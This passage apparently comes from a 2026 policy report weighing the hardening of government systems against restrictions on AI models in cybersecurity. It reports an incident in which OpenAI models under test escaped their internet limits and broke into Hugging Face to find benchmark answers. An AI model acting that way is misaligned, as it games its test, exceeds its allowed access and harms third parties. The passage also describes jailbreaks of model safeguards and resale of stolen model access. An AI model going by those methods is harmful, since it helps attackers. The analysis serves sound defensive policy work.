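A shortage of skilled staff is probably the tightest limit. Vanguardia's *Enfrenta México déficit de 77 mil especialistas en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an estimate by UNIAT, a Mexican university, that the country lacks 77,000 cybersecurity specialists. UNIAT teaches technology, so it benefits from such estimates, and the figure covers the whole economy, not just government. NVI Noticias' *Ciberseguridad en México, bajo presión por más ataques y menos recursos* (2026) describes security teams that face more attacks with fewer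 resources and are close to burnout. Mexican law also bars public servants from earning more than the president, so an agency can't match a bank's offer to a senior specialist if it exceeds that cap.

Contractors can fill some of the gaps, but agency staff have to check their work. Private firms ran the publicly owned platforms in the Chronus leak. ATDT has responded to this dependence by writing more software itself. Aguilar Alcántara (2026) reports in *Simplificación de trámites de ATDT reduce el tiempo de respuesta* that replacing outside suppliers saved 3.4 billion pesos, or about $190 million at 18 pesos to the dollar.

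This solves one problem but may create another, because only the Mexican government uses ATDT's own programs, so the agency has to find and fix their flaws itself for as long as anyone uses them. The agency really saves money only if it spends part of the savings on that work.

### What aid can pay for

After the 2022 cyberattacks, the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million to rebuild its defences, including a central team to monitor government networks. That is about $5 per inhabitant, compared with about £3 for Britain's £210 million cyber action plan, though British departments also spend from their own budgets. The American aid was generous by that measure, but it was announced almost a year after the attacks and was less than the $30 million that businesses reported losing each day.

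The World Bank set up a trust fund for cybersecurity in 2021, with money from Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. It mainly pays for studies, advice and training. Larger sums for cybersecurity tend to be part of the Bank's loans for digital government, so they are hard to add up. In July 2025 the United States closed USAID, the aid agency that had run several cybersecurity programmes in other countries.

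Donors often find it easier to pay for a new system than for its upkeep, because a project has an end date. If a system costs $5 million to build and 15% of that each year to maintain, the donor pays the $5 million and the ministry pays $750,000 a year. After seven years, the ministry has paid more than the donor. If it can't find the money, the system goes unmaintained and becomes a legacy system.

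Richard Heeks, who studies technology and development at the University of Manchester, estimated in 2003 that 35% of e-government projects in poorer countries failed totally, 50% failed partly and 15% succeeded. The estimate is old and rough, and the projects were not security projects, but it is a reason to be careful with plans that depend on replacing every old system.

Cybersecurity aid itself is harder to evaluate. A project can easily count the officials it trained or the strategies it helped write, and those numbers can rise without any server becoming safer. Several countries, most of them rich, had set up national centres to help people clean infected computers, but Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how quickly the Conficker worm disappeared.

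A donor could instead pay for a regional version of Britain's scanning service, which could serve many small governments at once, and check each month whether the number of open flaws was falling. The service would need permission from each government, and some would not want a foreign organisation to hold a list of their weaknesses.

### Who gets defensive AI first?

Governments in rich countries have been among the selected partners that get the strongest models first. In July 2026, Forbes México's *Agencia de defensa cibernética de EU usa Mythos de Anthropic* reported that CISA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to search US government code for flaws that spies and criminals could use. Britain ran its own trial in June.

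Ee and Kraprayoon feared a divide between organisations with the best AI and those without it, and the same divide can exist between countries. A country without the best AI still benefits when an American agency finds a flaw in PHP or Linux, because the resulting patch is available to everyone, but it gets no such help with flaws in its own tax portal.

A ministry in a middle-income country may lack somebody to check the AI's findings and repair the flaws that are real. The fees are a small part of the problem, because a Mexican or Kenyan ministry could afford what Britain's trial paid to AI companies. Language isn't much of a barrier either, since the attacker in Mexico wrote to Claude in Spanish.

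Access to an AI model can also end without warning. During the brief American export restrictions of June 2026, a foreign agency that had built its checks around one of the two restricted Anthropic models could have been forced to stop partway through. An open-weight model carries less of that risk because the agency keeps its own copy. If open models are about eight months behind the leading ones, the agency would have weaker tools than the best-equipped attackers but the same tools as many ordinary attackers.

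An AI company could probably help most by offering early access and sending a few engineers to work inside the ministry for some months. Ee and Kraprayoon propose something close to this for American hospitals and utilities. A ministry might reasonably ask what a foreign company's engineers would be allowed to see.

### Is a shared cloud cheaper or riskier?

Small agencies with few specialists have a good reason to move to a shared cloud service, where one skilled team patches the servers for all of them. But many agencies can then lose their systems at once, as happened in Indonesia.

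Suppose 200 agencies each run their own servers, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach every year. On average, ten agencies suffer one each year. If they all move to a shared centre with a 1% yearly chance of a breach that hits everyone, the average falls to two agencies a year, but all 200 are hit at once, about once a century on average. The shared centre is the better choice on average, provided that the data are backed up elsewhere.

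Using a foreign company's cloud can protect a government's data in wartime, but it also adds a political risk. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed the law that had kept government data inside the country. Its agencies then copied important registers to cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles could not reach them. In July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft cut off the refiner's email and other services. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court. A ministry whose government falls out with Washington or Brussels could lose services in the same way.

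Cloud fees also recur every year, often in dollars, so a fall in the local currency immediately raises the whole bill. Cloud companies don't patch their customers' own programs or stop former employees from using old passwords. The valid logins in the Chronus leak would have worked on a modern server too.

A ministry can limit this dependence by keeping an offline copy of its data in the country, in a format another supplier can read, and testing every year that it can restore a service from it. That costs far less than running a second data centre. Costa Rica's customs office could have used such a copy in 2022, although the ministry would still have had to remove the intruders from its network before reconnecting anything.

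## What can restrictions on AI models achieve by comparison?

Restrictions can keep the newest hacking abilities away from most attackers for several months, until open-weight models catch up. They can also reduce some misuse that hardening cannot prevent, such as help with biological weapons. Different forms of restriction stop different people.

### Refusals, monitoring and account bans

An AI company can train its model to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, programs that check each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. Its staff can also monitor account activity and close accounts that attackers use.

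Refusals and classifiers have to work without information about who sent a request. Searching a server for weaknesses is the same work whether the owner or a thief asks for it, so attackers often claim to be security testers. The attacker in Mexico got past Claude's safeguards in about 40 minutes.

Some safeguards hold much better than others. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple tricks to try to get past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The tricks worked 64% to 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the comparison, and a skilled attacker would go beyond simple tricks. AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one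 model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to bypass will stop most amateurs until somebody shares the method.

Account bans usually come after some harm has happened. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign and closed accounts as it found them, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. It was still able to see the attackers' instructions and warn the targets, which nobody can do when attackers run an open-weight model.

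### Resold access

A banned attacker can buy access from someone else. In its November warning about AI-assisted attacks, the NCSC named illegal resellers as one source of the models attackers used.

A reseller collects accounts or access keys, which are long passwords that let a program use a model. Some are stolen, and others belong to accounts opened under false names. The reseller passes many buyers' requests through them, so the AI company sees only the account holder. In December 2024, Microsoft sued one such group, accusing it of using customers' stolen login details to get into Microsoft's AI services and reselling access with instructions for producing forbidden content. The security firm Sysdig estimated in 2024 that thieves using one victim's cloud account this way could run up a bill of more than $46,000 a day.

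Resale of model access defeats identity checks, and it weakens bans because the reseller can move customers to another account when the company closes one. The buyer still has to get past refusals and classifiers, unless the account belongs to a vetted defender for whom the company has relaxed the safeguards. A ministry that joins an early-access programme therefore has to protect its key as carefully as its data, because attackers could get this relaxed access through a ministry with poor security.

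No reliable estimate exists of how much access criminals buy this way.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a small group of organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The programme was meant to let makers of widely used software find and fix flaws in it before attackers had similar tools. Fasano and colleagues put the number of vulnerabilities found through the programme at more than 10,000.

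OpenAI chose wider distribution. Its trusted access programme gives qualifying defenders a version of its model with fewer restrictions, and their level of access depends on how thoroughly the company has vetted them. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms.

Z.ai also restricted access to a model, but only briefly. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the model's files for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After that, anyone could download it. OpenAI and Anthropic have a standing rule that organisations must register to use the models best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

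A software maker can fix a few urgent flaws in two weeks, but the median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to patch all its machines.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which combines hardening with a mild restriction on models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as an order to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security.

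The executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The developer of such a model can then let the government examine it before release. This access can last up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

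All of this is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly gives the government no power to license models or approve their release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus, criticised the order for leaving companies free to release powerful models. Later that month, the government put compulsory export restrictions on two Anthropic models, but these restrictions lasted only a few weeks.

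Executive Order 14409 also provides for a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information and more AI defence tools for state and local authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but none of these provisions binds developers in China.

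### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the maker's service. One test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners and eight experts. Each model tried each task five times. The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

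AISI then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

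In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the longer lag on The Last Ones as weaker evidence. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The network had no security staff, and the models faced no penalty for triggering an alarm. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so their real lag may be slightly shorter. The comparison also came too early to show how long open-weight models would take to match the big jump that closed models made in April.

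Newer tests suggest that an open-weight model may complete a task once well before it can do so reliably. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April. In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that it finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished six or seven times. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

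This difference in reliability probably matters most for unskilled attackers, who can't fix a failed run by hand as a professional can and have to wait for a better model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that closed models kept their clearest lead in long operations that require recovering from setbacks.

GLM-5.3 then narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks and it completed three at least once, the best result for any open-weight model so far.

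A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, considers GLM-5.3 roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, which would make the lag less than five months. Estimates vary by test, but most for 2026 fall between four and seven months. If that range holds, an open-weight model could match November's GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, a little earlier than the eight-month lag used by Ee and Kraprayoon implies.

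Price will not deter attackers for long either. AISI estimated that one long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What a few months' delay can do

The main argument for restrictions is that they give defenders time to install fixes before attackers get access to the models. Patching records from Qualys give a rough idea of how much this time helps. In 2025, 35% of affected machines were still unpatched four weeks after CISA listed a flaw. Linear interpolation between later data points gives about 19% after four months and 15% after seven. So a delay of a month or two gets most of the benefit of ordinary patching, while a longer one mainly helps agencies that have to rewrite or replace systems. Patching also can't begin until the vendor releases a fix, which can take months.

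How much a head start reduces the damage depends on how many defenders use it. Suppose a new AI ability lets attackers do £10 million of damage a month until defenders adapt, which takes eight months. If both sides get the ability on the same day, the damage is £80 million. If defenders get it five months earlier and start adapting at once, the damage falls to £30 million. If they wait until the attacks begin, the damage is still £80 million, but it comes later. If organisations that face a quarter of the damage use the head start and the rest wait, the total is £67.5 million.

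The head start also shrinks once attackers have a capable model, because each published fix points to a flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. This worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and cost about $1,000 in computing per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

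Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. About $100,000 of similar work against Chrome failed. Despite these limits, the experiment suggests that by autumn 2026 early access mostly gave software makers time to write a fix. Users then had to install it within days, which is the assumption behind the NCSC's advice to patch within hours.

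Whether the delay of Mythos Preview prevented much harm is disputed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the model's files in April. Others had predicted a disaster if criminals got hold of such a model. When Lambert wrote, GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months, and he saw a turbulent period with many serious flaws and more reported hacks, but no collapse of public infrastructure. He adds that the Firefox attack works only if somebody gets a user to visit the page.

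Lambert says he is not a security expert and is nervous about the prediction. The calm he cites may also have been partly a result of the delay, since large software makers had been fixing flaws with Mythos Preview for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. The NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks less than four weeks after Lambert's post.

### Can restrictions stop weak attackers altogether?

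Some would-be attackers probably give up when a model refuses, but nobody can count them. This effect is most plausible among people who use a well-known chatbot, do not know how to get around its safeguards and have no other tool.

That group seems to be shrinking. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary computer, because its 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) take up 160 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. But hosting companies run the model for customers, and Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any of the companies they used. They described the task as a security exercise, which an attacker could also do.

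Restrictions can permanently stop a weak attacker only if no open-weight model ever becomes reliable at the task the attacker needs help with. For most hacking tasks, restrictions only delay the attack, though someone who wants to attack a particular office may lose interest during the delay.

### When safeguards block the defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym when the models got around their limits on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how they uploaded a dataset that ran commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, collected login details there, and used ordinary misconfigurations to reach the main database. Bloomberg reported that this took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

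Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. To work out what the intruder had done, its security team had to analyze large logs full of real attack commands. The team first gave the logs to Claude Opus and Fable, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the stolen login details in the logs within the company.

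In an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the consultant Brian Williamson concludes that restrictions can at best delay determined hackers and may put defenders at a disadvantage. He wants policymakers to assume that skilled attackers will have capable models, and to make sure defenders have them too.

The incident supports his second point better than his first. An investigation lost time because a classifier could not check who was asking, and a company can fix that by verifying security teams before they need help. The incident gives little evidence about whether refusals delay attackers, since the intruder was a model that its own maker was testing. Bans and staged release don't apply to a company's own tests.

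A government security team can prepare for the same problem by registering for trusted access in advance and keeping an open-weight model on its own machines. Limits on open-weight models would remove the second option. The model that helped Hugging Face was the same one the Russian-language forums were discussing a month earlier.

### Hardening and restrictions compared

| | Hardening government systems | Restricting AI models |
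|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Hours to disconnect a system, weeks to patch, years to replace | On the day of release |
| Lasts | For as long as staff keep the system maintained | About four to seven months for each new hacking ability |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, and citizens during outages | AI companies, customers who wait and defenders who meet refusals |
| Who is covered | People who depend on the repaired systems | Everyone whom users of that model might attack |
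| How it fails | Forgotten machines, zero-days, stolen passwords, faulty updates | Tricks, resold accounts, theft of the model, open-weight rivals |

Restrictions help even people who do nothing to protect themselves. A village clinic with an unsupported server gets four months of partial protection from Anthropic's decision to hold back a model, without spending anything or knowing about it. But the clinic is unlikely to use those months to secure its server, and it faces the same attackers when they are over.

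When an agency misses a patch, it leaves one network open, which staff can still fix, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Restrictions on AI models therefore depend on the least careful developer, while hardening protects a country's systems whatever companies abroad decide.

Hardening also works against attackers who don't use AI. Requiring a second login factor would probably have stopped much of the Chronus leak in Mexico, where restrictions on AI models would have made no difference.

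Some attackers can get past both model restrictions and hardened systems. A foreign intelligence service may have its own strong model and an undisclosed zero-day, although isolation still makes its work harder. An employee with a valid login doesn't need a hacking tool or an unpatched server. Neither policy can recover data already stolen.

### Misuse that hardening cannot reach

Restrictions on AI models make it somewhat harder to plan a biological attack, trick a pensioner or spread forged documents, though they work much better against biological attacks than against the other two. Improving a ministry's servers doesn't make any of these harder.

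Someone seeking help with a dangerous virus needs expert knowledge that weak models give less reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training meaningful help with biological weapons. Delay is also more useful here, because society cannot quickly protect itself against a new virus. Covid-19 vaccines came out in less than a year, a record, but a lag of four to seven months would be shorter than that. AISI warns that its figures for hacking cannot be carried over to other abilities, so the lag in biology may be quite different.

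Executive Order 14409 does little to close this gap. Its classified test measures hacking ability, so a model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not count as a covered model.

Defenses comparable to hardening also exist for biological misuse. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can store protective equipment. A government that chose to harden old computers instead of restricting AI models would have to pay for these defenses separately.

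Fraud and propaganda work with much less capable models. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Criminals can run the tools for this on their own computers, so holding back the newest model changes little. Account bans can still disrupt a campaign that relies on one company's service. EU rules require machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, sound and text, which can help honest platforms label them, but a fraudster with an open-weight model can leave the marks out. Requiring a second person to confirm large payments by phone would probably have protected Arup better than any limit on AI.

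### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models they had not released. They had told the US government first, and in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

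Both companies brought their own move to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's NCSC had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

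Keeping the models unreleased let the companies find the weaknesses before attackers could use the same models to do so. Withholding the methods gives everyone else time to act. But restrictions cannot repair an algorithm, so the danger ends only when each organisation has replaced it.

Restrictions probably provide only limited time. Two companies reached their results independently, so a third developer may do so as well, and anyone who reads the announcement knows that there is something to find. If open-weight models lag in this kind of mathematics by about as much as they do in hacking, one could be capable of the same work between April and July 2027, the same months in which the companies' own deadline falls. However, a lag measured on hacking tests is a poor guide to discoveries in mathematics.

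Governments had planned for a much slower change. British guidance from 2025 gives organisations until 2028 to find where they use the old cryptography, until 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. In 2024 the White House estimated that the change would cost American civilian agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years. An agency first has to list every website, smart card and link between databases that relies on an old algorithm. Some legacy systems can't be updated by their makers, because those makers no longer exist.

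Withholding details makes upgrades harder to plan. An administrator who doesn't know which algorithm is weak cannot tell whether to upgrade the payroll link or the patient portal first, so officials who do know will have to advise on the order without revealing too much. An attacker may also have stored encrypted messages recorded years ago. If one of the weak algorithms protected those messages, neither the companies' silence nor a faster upgrade will keep them secret once the method for breaking it becomes known.
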